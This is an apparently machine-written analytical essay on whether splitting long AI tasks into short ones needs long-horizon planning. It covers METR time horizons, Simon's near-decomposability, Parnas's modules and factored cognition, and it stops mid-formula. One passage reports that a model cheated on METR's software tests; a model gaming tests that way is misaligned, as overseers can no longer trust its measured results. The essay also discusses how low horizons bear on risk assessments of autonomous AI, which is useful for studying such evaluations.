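# Whether dividing a long task into short ones itself requires long-horizon competence

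## The question and the terms it needs

Task decomposition is the division of a large piece of work into smaller ones that different people or programs can do separately. It is especially attractive in artificial intelligence because AI models are much more reliable on short tasks than on long ones. A model that can do an hour's programming but not a year's might still complete a year-long project if it received the work an hour at a time. The objection is that someone has to divide the project, keep track of it and put the results together, and this may take the same competence that the division was meant to make unnecessary.

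Building a web browser from scratch is a long task, which the programming-tools company Cursor has tried with a large group of AI agents. A browser has to fetch a page over the network, turn its markup into a tree of elements, work out where each element goes, draw the result, run the page's scripts, and keep hostile pages away from the user's files. Suppose this takes several thousand hours of skilled work, and a model can reliably do one-hour programming tasks. An executor is a person or model that carries out one assigned subtask. With enough executors, there would be someone to do every hour of the programming.

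Four jobs remain. Someone must choose the cuts, such as whether layout and scripting are separate subtasks and which comes first. Someone must specify the interfaces, meaning what information each subtask needs about the others and what it must deliver to them. Someone must track progress and notice when a finished piece makes a planned one unnecessary. Someone must also integrate the results into one working program and repair what does not fit. The planner is whatever person, model or procedure does these jobs. None of them is obviously a one-hour task. Writing down one interface may take an hour, but knowing whether it is right depends on parts of the browser that nobody has written yet.

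Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, argues that big tasks can't be split freely into small ones. If they could, automating every one-second task would be enough to automate the whole economy. Epoch AI calls this absurd, because splitting introduces context dependence (a piece makes sense only to someone who knows about the other pieces) and makes it harder to do credit assignment (working out which earlier step caused a bad result). The argument seems right about one-second tasks, but it leaves open whether long tasks can be split into one-hour or one-day pieces, which can include much more context. Most of the disagreement is about pieces of that size.

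### What a time horizon measures

The usual measure of how well AI models handle long tasks is the time horizon, which METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

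METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. (For some tasks it relies on estimates.) It runs the model six times on every task, then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

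p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the time at which p is one half, which is the 50% time horizon. So the number describes the difficulty of tasks. It does not say how long the model can run, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Recent time-horizon estimates are large and uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Only five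 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were 16 hours or longer.

METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes much longer tasks, some more open-ended ones, and a continuing exponential trend, based on reporting by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That figure deserves some caution because it has passed through two outlets.

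The kind of task behind the numbers matters more here. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the 2025 paper's list of ways the tasks differ from real work, one of which is that no task involves interacting with other autonomous agents. A model on a ten-hour METR task still has to plan the work itself, but it doesn't have to fit that work to a colleague's half-finished module or decide what counts as done.

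METR also excludes work that falls apart into pieces by itself. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The typical long task, on METR's account, is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. So a time horizon concerns work that nobody can split *trivially*. Whether a skilled planner could split it is a further question, and the measurement does not settle it. (A proposed alternative, the decomposed time horizon, compares the AI with a relay of humans who each leave after one shift.)

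On real work the figures are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's coding agents succeeded alone on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most, far short of a work week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) takes such data as proof that benchmark horizons mislead. The data do at least show that a horizon measured on one set of tasks may not apply to another, but they don't show that planning causes the lower success rates, since real tasks also depend on unwritten context and have less clear standards of success. A result from METR's November update is a little more relevant to planning. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and according to Newsroom America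 its staff considered none of the designs useful. Deciding how to divide a project is also design work, and it may take a long time to learn whether the division was good.

### Slips and bad cuts

Suppose a project has 100 subtasks and succeeds only if all of them are done correctly. If an executor does each one correctly 99% of the time and failures are independent, the project's chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To raise that to 90%, the executor would have to do each subtask correctly about 99.9% of the time.

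Applied to time, the same reasoning gives the constant-failure-rate model, which the philosopher Toby Ord has proposed as a reading of METR's data. If a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its success rate halves with each further stretch as long as its 50% horizon:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

The constant-failure-rate model fits the data reasonably well, though not exactly, because the failure rate seems to fall as a task goes on. For long tasks, its predictions differ greatly from those of the logistic curve. Epoch AI notes that for the best model in the 2025 paper, the horizon at 80% success was about a quarter of the horizon at 50%, which corresponds to β = 1 in the logistic curve. At ten times the 50% horizon, that curve gives a success rate of about 9% and the constant-failure-rate model gives about 0.1%, though neither extrapolation is very reliable that far out.

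The best argument for dividing a long project into subtasks comes from the same arithmetic that makes long projects look unreliable. If each of 100 subtasks has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 37%. If someone checks every subtask and a second executor redoes any that failed, both attempts at a subtask fail only once in 10,000 times, and the chance that all 100 succeed rises to 99%. This works because the failures are independent and the check catches them.

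A planner's errors have neither property. Suppose the browser's planner separates layout from scripting and specifies that layout will compute every position once, after the scripts have finished. Many pages contain scripts that move an element and immediately read its new position. The browser will break on these pages even if every executor meets the specification and every subtask passes its test. A second executor with the same instructions would build the same wrong thing.

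Planning errors are worse mainly because they are harder to repair, not because they make failure more likely. If no executor ever slips, and the planner makes ten cuts, each right 99% of the time and each governing ten of the 100 subtasks, the average number of spoiled subtasks is still one. But about 90% of projects now have no spoiled subtasks, compared with 37% when the errors were scattered, and the rest lose ten or more at once. Redoing those subtasks does not fix the problem. Somebody has to suspect that the cut itself is wrong and know enough about both sides of it to draw a better one.

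### Two senses of long-horizon competence

Long-horizon competence is the ability to make choices now that serve a goal reached only after a long series of dependent steps. In practice, people use the phrase for two abilities, and it is possible to have one without the other.

Long-horizon competence can mean solo completion, which is carrying a long task from start to finish without help and is what a time horizon measures. The term can also mean foresight, the ability to judge how a choice made now will affect the project's end. An experienced software architect may look over a design for an afternoon and see which decision will cause problems in six months, without having the time or patience to write any of the code. Conversely, a program might work for weeks by repeatedly fixing whichever test fails next. It would finish some very long tasks with hardly any foresight, though it would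 presumably do badly wherever the tests gave no warning.

Much of the dispute over decomposition arises because people have different abilities in mind, either solo completion or foresight. The claim that division removes the need for long-horizon competence is plainly true of solo completion, because no executor has to do all of the work. The objection is about foresight, since someone must still judge where to divide the task, and even thousands of executors on short shifts don't supply that judgment. The claim and the objection can both be correct, but they leave open how much foresight a decent division requires and whether a system that lacks solo completion can have that much.

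It also matters why models fail on long tasks, and poor planning is only one proposed reason. Long tasks have more steps, so there are more chances to make a mistake. They tend to be vaguer and to require judgement or taste, and they may need specialised knowledge that the model lacks. A model deep into a long task is working from a long record of its own output, which may look unlike anything in its training, and mistakes in that record may lead to more. Models also manage time and effort poorly, misjudging how long things take or persisting with a failing approach. The record may also outgrow the context window, the amount of text a language model can take in at one time, so the model has to keep usable notes. Several of these problems may arise because training has included many more short tasks than long ones.

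Dividing a long task helps with some of these difficulties but not others. Slips become easier to catch, and an executor that starts fresh has no long record to mislead it. Division does not supply missing expertise, since a hundred one-hour tasks in unfamiliar cryptography still require knowledge the executor lacks. The planner also has to resolve what is vague in the task and budget the effort. If models fail at long tasks mainly through slips, division should therefore help enormously, but if they fail mainly through bad judgement, it will mostly move the failure to the planner. Slips are probably not the only cause, since a simple version of that account does not explain why horizons differ so much between fields.

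### Factored cognition, and what hangs on the answer

The most ambitious form of decomposition splits up thinking itself. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can divide hard thinking into small subtasks, each solvable without knowledge of the wider task. HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an idealisation by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is an extreme version of this idea. A human has a short time to answer a question, but he may delegate smaller questions to copies of himself, who may do the same. Nobody in the resulting tree works for long or sees all of it. Each member plans as well as executes, because he decides how to split his own question. If such a tree could match a year of one person's careful thought, people could assemble foresight from short pieces of work. The person at the top would still have to decide how to split the original question in the short time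 he has.

The question matters because people use time horizons to judge how dangerous a model is. METR tends to prioritise measurements that feed into assessments of risk from autonomous AI. In those assessments a low horizon is reassuring, because a model that fails at most day-long tasks does not look able to run a months-long operation by itself. It is much less reassuring if division needs no long-horizon competence, since a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, could then give the model the long project in short pieces. If division does need such competence, a low horizon is still somewhat reassuring, but only where no capable human does the planning. The question will remain as horizons rise, because a model that can do a week's work could still be given parts of a project that takes years.

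There are four main positions.

1. A planner must grasp the whole project in order to cut it well, so division hands the need for long-horizon competence to the planner and does not remove it.
2. Planning a project is a much shorter task than doing it, so a model may be able to plan work that it could never carry out alone.
3. Nobody has to plan the whole in advance, because it is enough to plan a few steps, do the first, look at the result and plan again.
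4. A project needs no central planner at all, since workers can coordinate through the traces they leave in a shared environment, such as code, tests and notes.

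## The case that a planner must hold the whole project in view

The argument for the first position has four steps.

1. Executors can work separately only if the cuts follow the project's real dependencies, so that no subtask needs much from inside another.
2. Many dependencies are visible only to someone who considers the whole project, and some appear only late in the work.
3. Whoever makes good cuts at the start must therefore foresee dependencies that nobody has met yet.
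4. That foresight is a form of long-horizon competence, so division has moved the need for it from the executors to the planner and has not removed it.

According to this argument, a planner needs foresight to divide a project so that the executors can finish it, but doesn't have to be capable of doing the work. The argument also accepts that anyone can divide a project in some way, for example by splitting the browser into a hundred files of equal length.

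### What makes a cut good

The classic account of how to divide a system well comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside each part.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and poorly insulated partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room will even out in a few hours, while the rooms will take days. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others over short periods. Over long periods it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the whole building.

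A project divides well where the parts depend little on each other. In the browser, fetching a page can probably be separated from drawing it, since the drawing code needs the page but not the details of the connection. Layout and scripting are more closely connected, and a planner might wrongly separate them.

The building example partly supports both sides. Heat leaking through the walls is negligible for hours but decisive after days, so a planner who watched for only an afternoon would conclude that the rooms had no effect on one another. The argument is about dependencies of this kind. But a planner who knows where the walls are needs only one number per room, so holding the whole project in view may not require much information.

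It is unclear how many projects divide into parts that barely affect one another. Simon granted that such systems, which he called nearly decomposable, are a tiny share of all conceivable ones, but he thought them common in nature because systems that form out of stable parts form much faster than systems that don't. He illustrated this with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. This takes 111 assemblies in all, but an interruption undoes only the one he is working on.

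If p is the chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, the average number of additions he needs for an unbroken run of n is

((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

With p at 1%, Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions for a watch. Hora needs about 10.6 for each of his 111 assemblies, or roughly 1,170, so he is about 2,000 times faster. (Simon's own figure was 4,000. Teaching notes from MIT credit Nancy Lynch with pointing out that his calculation is wrong, though only by a factor of two.)

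As with checking every subtask, a slip spoils only a little work. But Hora could work this way only because he had designed his watches in groups of ten parts that would hold together on their own. Choosing those groups required knowing a lot about the watch, and the calculation leaves out the time this took. Simon's explanation of why good divisions are common in nature doesn't help here, because it relies on unstable combinations having fallen apart long ago. No such process has removed the bad divisions of a project that nobody has attempted.

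Simon also noted an exception in his own field. Most industries trade mainly with a few others, but household consumption is strongly linked to nearly all of them. Large projects often have a similar component. In the browser it is security, which can't be confined to one module because a hostile page might attack through the network code, the layout code or the scripts.

### Two divisions of the same program

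David Parnas's 1972 paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* gives a more concrete case from software engineering. It divides one small program in two ways. The program makes an index. It reads lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. If the lines are titles, a reader can then look up a title by any word in it. Parnas thought a good programmer could write the program in a week or two, but treated it as a large project for the sake of the example.

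The first division follows the order of the processing. One module reads the lines into memory, one makes the shifts, one alphabetises them, one prints the result, and a fifth runs the other four in sequence. Small-scale experiments suggested to Parnas that most programmers would divide the program roughly this way.

The second division has a separate module for storing lines. The other modules can access the stored text only by calling this module, for example to get the third character of the second word of line 40, and they don't depend on how it finds that character. The shifting and alphabetising modules hide their methods from the rest of the program in the same way.

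Both divisions work, and Parnas pointed out that the two finished programs could even be identical when they run. The difference appears when someone wants to change an early decision.

| Decision that someone changes | Division by processing steps | Division by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One module changes | One module changes |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module changes | Only line storage changes |
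| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module changes | Only line storage changes |
| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of writing them out | Shifting, alphabetising and printing change | Only shifting changes |
| Alphabetising everything in advance | Printing depends on it, so the change is difficult | Only alphabetising changes |

Parnas concluded that a planner should start from a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and almost never from a flowchart of the processing. Each decision then gets a module that hides it from the other modules. The division by decisions also lets people start work separately much sooner, because its interfaces are mostly the names of functions and the types of their inputs. In the flowchart division, the interfaces are complicated tables whose format affects everyone's efficiency, so the groups have to design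 them together.

This is good evidence that dependencies can stay hidden until late. A test of the finished index would not reveal which division was better, and the one most programmers would choose was worse. Even Parnas made a small mistake in his division, which he called a design error. He had specified the order in which the shifting module would list its shifts, and realised only in hindsight that the other modules didn't need this. The specification ruled out a version that produced the shifts already in alphabetical order, which would have left the alphabetising module nothing to do. If an expert on dividing programs can make such an error in a program that takes a week or two, a planner who divides several thousand hours of work will presumably make many.

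Still, Parnas's method requires less foresight than the argument claims. A planner who hides the storage format doesn't have to know what the format will become. He only has to suspect that someone may want to change it. It is usually easier to say which decisions are doubtful than to say how they will turn out, and a planner who walls off the doubtful ones has made a good cut without foreseeing the dependency. (The evidence is also fairly thin. Parnas worked through two small examples and measured no development times, and he described his view that the second division is easier to understand as subjective.)

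### When the walls leak

Hiding a decision inside a module works only as long as nobody outside the module needs to know about it. Programmers call an interface a leaky abstraction when its users sometimes have to understand how the module behind it works, and such leaks are very common in the design of new things.

The solution to a problem in one part of a project often lies in another part, even when the parts look like separate subtasks with clear interfaces. For example, a team inventing an optical instrument needs a laser, an algorithm that interprets the signal, a programmable chip to run the algorithm, and a list of what the users require. If the laser drifts as it warms up, someone who has only the laser's specification will look for a better laser or add a cooler, but the best solution may be to change the algorithm so that it estimates the drift and subtracts it. If the chip is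 too slow, the best solution may be to take fewer measurements per second, because the users never needed so many. An engineer may therefore end up studying laser data sheets and interviewing users, though he is not the team's best person at either.

Between them, the team's members have the necessary knowledge, since one knows the algorithm and another knows the laser. But the laser specialist has no reason to ask about the algorithm unless he already partly understands it, and a planner could tell him to ask only after seeing the connection.

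Real teams deal with this by explaining things to one another until their knowledge overlaps heavily, which limits how finely they can divide the work. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk. If a manager replaces them with a hundred people who each work a tenth as long, the total hours are the same, but there are 4,950 pairs, and each person has a tenth of the time to learn what the others are doing. Most of those pairs will never need to talk, but here too a planner has to know the dependencies to tell which ones will.

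### What intermediate goals save, and what wrong ones cost

Knowing the dependencies can be very valuable, as a simplified search problem shows. If a project has 12 steps with 10 options at each, and exactly one sequence of choices succeeds, someone who can recognise success only at the end may have to try as many as 10^12 sequences.

If he has two correct intermediate goals, one to reach after step 4 and one after step 8, he can search three stretches of four steps separately. Each stretch has 10^4 possible sequences, so he has to try at most 30,000 in total, about 33 million times fewer than without the goals.

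If every sequence of choices leads to a different situation, there are 10^4 possible situations after step 4, and each has 10^4 continuations to step 8, so the planner must choose the two intermediate goals from 10^8 possible pairs. A planner who picks pairs blindly, and whose executors spend up to 30,000 trials finding out that a pair is wrong, may need 3 × 10^12 trials in all, three times as many as with no intermediate goals. Dividing the task into stages therefore saves no trials by itself, and badly chosen stages can require more trials than plain search.

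By the same numbers, a planner can be wrong very often and still be worth having. If it finds the right pair on the hundredth attempt, the executors run at most 3 million trials, less than 1/300,000 of 10^12. Moderate foresight can therefore be nearly as good as perfect foresight, provided that failures are easy to detect and waste little time or effort. This proviso matters a great deal, because a computer can abandon 30,000 trials in a moment, but a company that has built half a browser on the wrong intermediate goal has lost months.

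Even correct subgoals may interfere with each other. Researchers in automated planning call a set of subgoals serializable if someone can achieve them one at a time, in some order, without undoing earlier ones. Simon's example of a safe is an ideal case. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly would go through half of the 100^10 possibilities on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, he needs only about 50 trials per dial, or 500 in total, and never has to touch a finished dial again.

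Suppose instead that turning any dial also shifts every dial to its right. The dials still click, and 500 trials are still enough, but only if the burglar works from left to right. If he works from right to left, each new dial he turns spoils all the ones he has finished. The ten subgoals are the same in both cases, and he could attempt them in more than 3.6 million orders. But he can work out the right order without foresight, in a minute or so, by turning one dial and seeing which others move.

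There are also many ways to divide a project, apart from the order in which its parts are done. Three components can be grouped in five ways, since they can all be together, all be separate, or form a pair and a single in three different ways. Four components allow 15 divisions, ten allow 115,975, and twenty allow about 52 trillion. No planner examines them all, and near-decomposability explains why planners usually don't have to. If layout and scripting obviously belong together, a planner can immediately rule out every division that separates them. The counts are therefore a poor measure of how hard planning is for someone who knows the components, but with so many possible divisions, someone who doesn't know them is unlikely to find a good one by luck.

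### Work that may have no good cuts

The argument so far has assumed that a good division exists but is hard to find. Some critics of factored cognition doubt that one exists for the hardest intellectual work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the challenge specific in a 2018 exchange with Paul Christiano, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published. Christiano had proposed capability amplification, which builds a more capable system out of many copies of a weaker agent. Yudkowsky imagined clever agents that each run for at most one day in total, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can understand algebra by the end of the day. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without computing the full table of second derivatives.

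He chose the example because he could think of no everyday metaphor for it. One can explain a second derivative to a beginner as acceleration, but a person who doesn't understand calculus could neither invent Hessian-free optimization nor use an explanation of it to design anything. The idea takes more than a day to grasp, so no agent ever grasps it. The agents could still pass symbols around according to rules, and the system as a whole might then compute the right answer. But in that case they would be running a program that none of them understood, and somebody would have to have written the program. (Yudkowsky's main concern was that the agents' good intentions would not carry over to a system whose thoughts they couldn't follow.)

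The challenge goes further than the numbered argument because, in a tree of one-day agents, the planner also has only one day. If only someone who understands calculus can see a good way to divide the problem, no agent in the tree can see it.

Christiano replied that people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time, and that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far cognitive work can be decomposed. He proposed finding simple tasks about which their intuitions differed and running the experiment. That seems the right response when neither side had much evidence, but he did not produce a division, so the challenge remains unanswered.

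It is less clear how much the challenge matters for present AI models. Yudkowsky's agents fail because they have to learn the mathematics from the beginning every day. Every fresh copy of a language model already knows calculus, so an hour of its work can draw on what would take a person years to learn. But it starts each shift without whatever the project itself has discovered. The challenge therefore still applies to work that depends on new concepts, if those concepts take longer than a shift to absorb from notes, but it applies much less to building a browser.

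A broader version of the doubt starts from ordinary working life, where good interfaces between specialists are rare. A business owner who knows what he wants and a lawyer who knows contracts will often write a worse contract together than one person who knew both would, even though people have had centuries to improve the arrangement and could make money by doing so. The same is true of a product designer and a programmer. Good coordination is also rare, and large organisations tend to have more trouble with it than small ones. If clean divisions of intellectual work were easy to find, people ought to have found more of them by now.

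Everyone in this debate accepts that some work divides well, as it does on an assembly line. Critics argue that a scheme in which nobody ever does a long piece of work needs every part of the project to be divisible, so one exception defeats it. If a project contains 50 hard subproblems and each independently has a 95% chance of allowing a good division, the chance that all of them do is only about 8%.

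One reply is that companies with thousands of employees get more done than any individual could. But some of those employees spend years on one problem, and nothing shows that the company could do without them. A better reply is that human organisations are a poor guide to groups of AI models. Employees compete for budgets and credit, while copies of one model might all just want the task done. A company also has to teach its procedures to each new employee, whereas a procedure that works for one copy of a model can be used by all of them without being taught to each one. But conflicting interests can't fully explain coordination problems, since small start-ups whose staff all want the same thing still have them. The business owner and his lawyer may also want the same contract, but they write a worse one because neither can easily tell which parts of the other's knowledge matter.

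The point about exceptions is also weaker outside factored cognition. A single subproblem that resists division defeats a scheme that forbids all long work. But if a capable person or a stronger model is allowed to take over that subproblem, executors with short horizons can still do the rest.

### Whose knowledge, and when

The evidence strongly supports the claim that dividing a project well requires knowing how its parts depend on each other. To conclude that a planner must hold the whole project in view, one must also assume that a single mind needs this knowledge and needs it at the start.

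Software designers value conceptual integrity, which means that all parts of a system follow the same few ideas, and the simplest way to get it is to let one person or a very small group decide the design. But a system can work without it. The optical instrument needs only people whose knowledge overlaps enough for someone to ask the laser specialist about the algorithm, rather than one person who knows everything. Sometimes even overlap is unnecessary, since a buyer who sees a price rise can respond to a shortage without knowing its cause.

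Even if someone must know a project's dependencies, they must foresee them at the start only if learning them later would be too late. Hora had to foresee them, because his watches had to be designed as subassemblies of ten parts before he assembled the first one. The burglar with the linked dials could learn them as he went. Projects presumably lie between these two cases, depending on how early a bad division becomes apparent and how much work someone must discard to change it.

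Knowledge of the dependencies may also come from earlier projects. Simon wrote that problem solving is guided by feedback from what one has just tried and by experience of similar problems, and that experience can remove the need for search altogether. Experience can guide how a task is divided as well as how it is solved. When Parnas and his colleagues divided up a programming-language translator, they found that the same division worked for a compiler, which translates a program before it runs, and for several kinds of interpreter, which run the program directly. Many of the routines needed only slight changes.

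For familiar projects, then, a planner can rely on what others have already learned. People have built browsers for decades and have found out from experience how layout and scripting depend on each other. A planner who copies the structure of an existing browser benefits from that knowledge even if they couldn't have discovered it themselves. A successful browser project may therefore show only that a model has read enough browser code to know how to divide the work, and not that it could divide up a kind of program nobody has written.

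## The case that planning a project is a much shorter task than doing it

Even if a planner has to know how a project's parts depend on each other, using that knowledge may not take long. An architect can spend a few weeks drawing a house that takes a year to build.

Several people can also share the planning. The first could divide the browser into ten large parts, such as networking, layout and scripting, and specify what each must deliver to the others. Someone else could divide up layout when it's time to build it, and by then would know more about what layout has to do. No planning session needs to be long, and nobody has to think about the internal details of more than one part at a time.

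### What planning adds to the labour

Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours. A planner divides it into ten parts of 100 hours, ten more planners divide each of those into ten parts of 10 hours, and another hundred divide those into one-hour tasks. This takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 planning episodes. If each lasts an hour, planning adds about 11% to the labour. (Hora's watch, with its 111 assemblies, has the same structure.)

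The percentage hardly depends on the size of the project. If planners divide the work b ways at each of d levels, there are b^d tasks and

(b^d − 1) / (b − 1)

planning episodes, so there is roughly one episode for every b − 1 tasks. A million-hour project divided by ten at six levels needs 111,111 episodes, which is still 11%. Dividing by two each time would nearly double the labour, and dividing by a hundred would add only 1%, but then each planner would have to keep track of a hundred parts.

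The least realistic assumption here is that dividing up 1,000 hours of work takes no longer than dividing up ten. Suppose instead that planning takes 1% of the hours being divided. The first planning episode then takes ten hours, the next ten take an hour each, and the last hundred take six minutes each. The total is 30 hours, less than before, but the longest episode now grows with the project. For a 2,000-hour year of work, that episode would take 20 hours, or two and a half days. If planning took 10% instead, the episode would last five weeks. The argument therefore depends less on the total amount of planning than on how long the first and largest division takes.

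There is little good data on this. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, recommended giving a third of a software schedule to planning. If the same share applied to labour, 1,000 hours of other work would need 500 hours of planning, more than four times as much as in the example. But this was a rule of thumb from his own experience, not a measurement. The share is also hard to define, because planning continues while other people build. *Putnam, Norden, Rayleigh Curves* credits Peter Norden, also of IBM, with observing in 1963 that a project consists of overlapping phases, each with its own natural team size.

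### A small chance of a bad cut

Short planning episodes can still go wrong. If each of the 111 episodes has a 2% chance of containing an undetected mistake in dividing the task, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.98^111, or about 11%. To raise that to 90%, planners would have to reduce the chance of an undetected mistake in each episode to below 0.1%.

One bad cut doesn't necessarily ruin the project, since most of the cuts govern only ten hours of work. The first governs all 1,000. On average, though, each level puts the same amount of work at risk. The first episode has a 2% chance of spoiling 1,000 hours, which is 20 hours on average. The ten episodes below it each have a 2% chance of spoiling 100 hours, which is also 20 in total, and the last hundred episodes add another 20. If a very reliable person took over just the first 11 episodes, 11 hours of that person's time would remove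 about two thirds of the expected damage. (This assumes that a bad cut spoils only the work below it, which is false if its effects leak into other parts.)

An error rate of 2% is also hard to achieve. A model with a one-hour time horizon fails at half of all one-hour tasks. To succeed at 98% of them, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 34 hours under the constant-failure-rate model, or about 49 hours under the logistic curve with β = 1. So even if every planning episode is an ordinary one-hour task, a model with a one-hour horizon is not nearly reliable enough to do the planning.

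There is only weak evidence for the common claim among software engineers that a design error costs a hundred times as much to fix after release as during design. The figure comes mainly from a few companies' projects in the 1970s, and the usual estimates for small projects are much lower. Errors that survive until release may also be harder to fix for other reasons, so the ratio doesn't show how much of the extra cost comes from the delay. Early design errors probably do tend to be expensive, but the hundredfold figure is too unreliable to use in a calculation like the one above.

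### Chaining weeks into a year

If planning is short, a system that can do week-long tasks should be able to do a year's work by chaining about fifty of them. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that once a model can do tasks of a given length, an orchestrator (a program that assigns work to copies of the model) should be able to cut any project into pieces of that length. The reader guessed that eight-hour pieces would be enough for most tasks, and wondered how a human could even help with a week of work too interconnected to divide.

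If this is right, time horizons will rise steadily until they reach T and then shoot up, at least for well-specified tasks. Some forecasters expect a more gradual version of this. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues that humans complete long projects by using memory, organisation and planning to break them into subgoals. A model with these skills could use them on projects of any length. The essay therefore predicts that going from one-second to one-day tasks requires more new skills than going from one-year to 100,000-year tasks, although the ratios are similar. Its example is Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years, one stage at a time. But this is a single success chosen in hindsight, and many founders who worked in stages must have failed.

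Growth of this kind would be faster than exponential. The group's leader, Kokotajlo, in *All of Daniel Kokotajlo's Comments + Replies*, has defended the idea, and once suggested that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months.

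With a constant doubling time of seven months, the horizon would double only ten times in that period, growing about a thousandfold.

Kokotajlo first argued that the trend must speed up eventually, because an AI that matches professionals on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Critics pointed out that this depends on the definition of a horizon. If it is the length of task that a model can complete, regardless of whether humans could, it might grow smoothly forever. Kokotajlo then became less confident in the definitional argument and put more weight on the intuition that going from one hour to ten is harder than going from one year to ten.

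The data offer little support for the intuition so far. The alignment researcher Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, considers it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's measurements. That is a strong reason not to claim that the measurements already show the acceleration. It is weaker evidence against the chaining argument, which predicts a change once models can complete tasks beyond a certain length and so may predict nothing unusual before then.

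A more serious problem for the chaining argument is that a week-long test task may not resemble a week of real work. Employers sometimes give people a week's trial for a job that will last years, which works because people who do well for a week usually go on doing well. AI models can already pass many work trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. The day-long tasks in METR's suite look more like work trials than like ordinary days at work, and week-long ones probably will too. By the time a model can do a real week's work, its measured horizon may therefore be several months. Once models can do a real week's work, chaining weeks into years seems much more plausible.

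METR (2026) also notes that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer visually than for software tasks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. A project that includes such work can't be a simple chain of week-long tasks, however good the plan is. The measurements are also least reliable at the lengths that matter here, because the human completion times for very long test tasks are more often guesses, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

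### A relay of people who each leave after a week

A more careful version of the argument came out of a 2026 exchange on the forum LessWrong. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt (2026), a researcher at Redwood Research, argued that AI models had become very good at large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He tentatively estimated their 50% time horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years, given a budget similar to the cost of a human.

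A commenter proposed a different measure for tasks on which a model can spend unlimited computation. It is the smallest number of hours, T, such that an unlimited supply of people could do the task if each worked on it for only T hours. Reimplementing an existing program would have a low T, because someone who knows little about the project can pick a failing test, look at the original program to see what should happen, write the missing code, and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. Looking for security vulnerabilities is similar, because different people can search in different places and then concentrate on the best leads. The commenter thought that the horizon for Greenblatt's tasks, measured this way, might be a few days or a week, though one person would need months or a year.

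The commenter also expected such a team to make huge numbers of mistakes wherever there were no tests, and to write code hard to maintain. AI reimplementations seemed to have roughly the same faults. This supports the comparison, although people working alone on a deadline can produce such code too.

Greenblatt mostly agreed, but he had not meant unlimited spending. He suggested a measure that limits labour, the decomposed time horizon. A model has a decomposed time horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each work for one week before someone else takes over, and the team uses at most about 100 times the labour that the task would normally require. He thought it reasonably likely that the decomposed time horizon on his tasks was only a few days.

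The cap is generous. For a 1,000-hour project it allows 100,000 hours, which is 2,500 people working 40 hours each, when 25 would be enough if handovers wasted no time. Suppose that each person needs c hours to catch up before doing anything useful. The relay then needs

T / (T − c)

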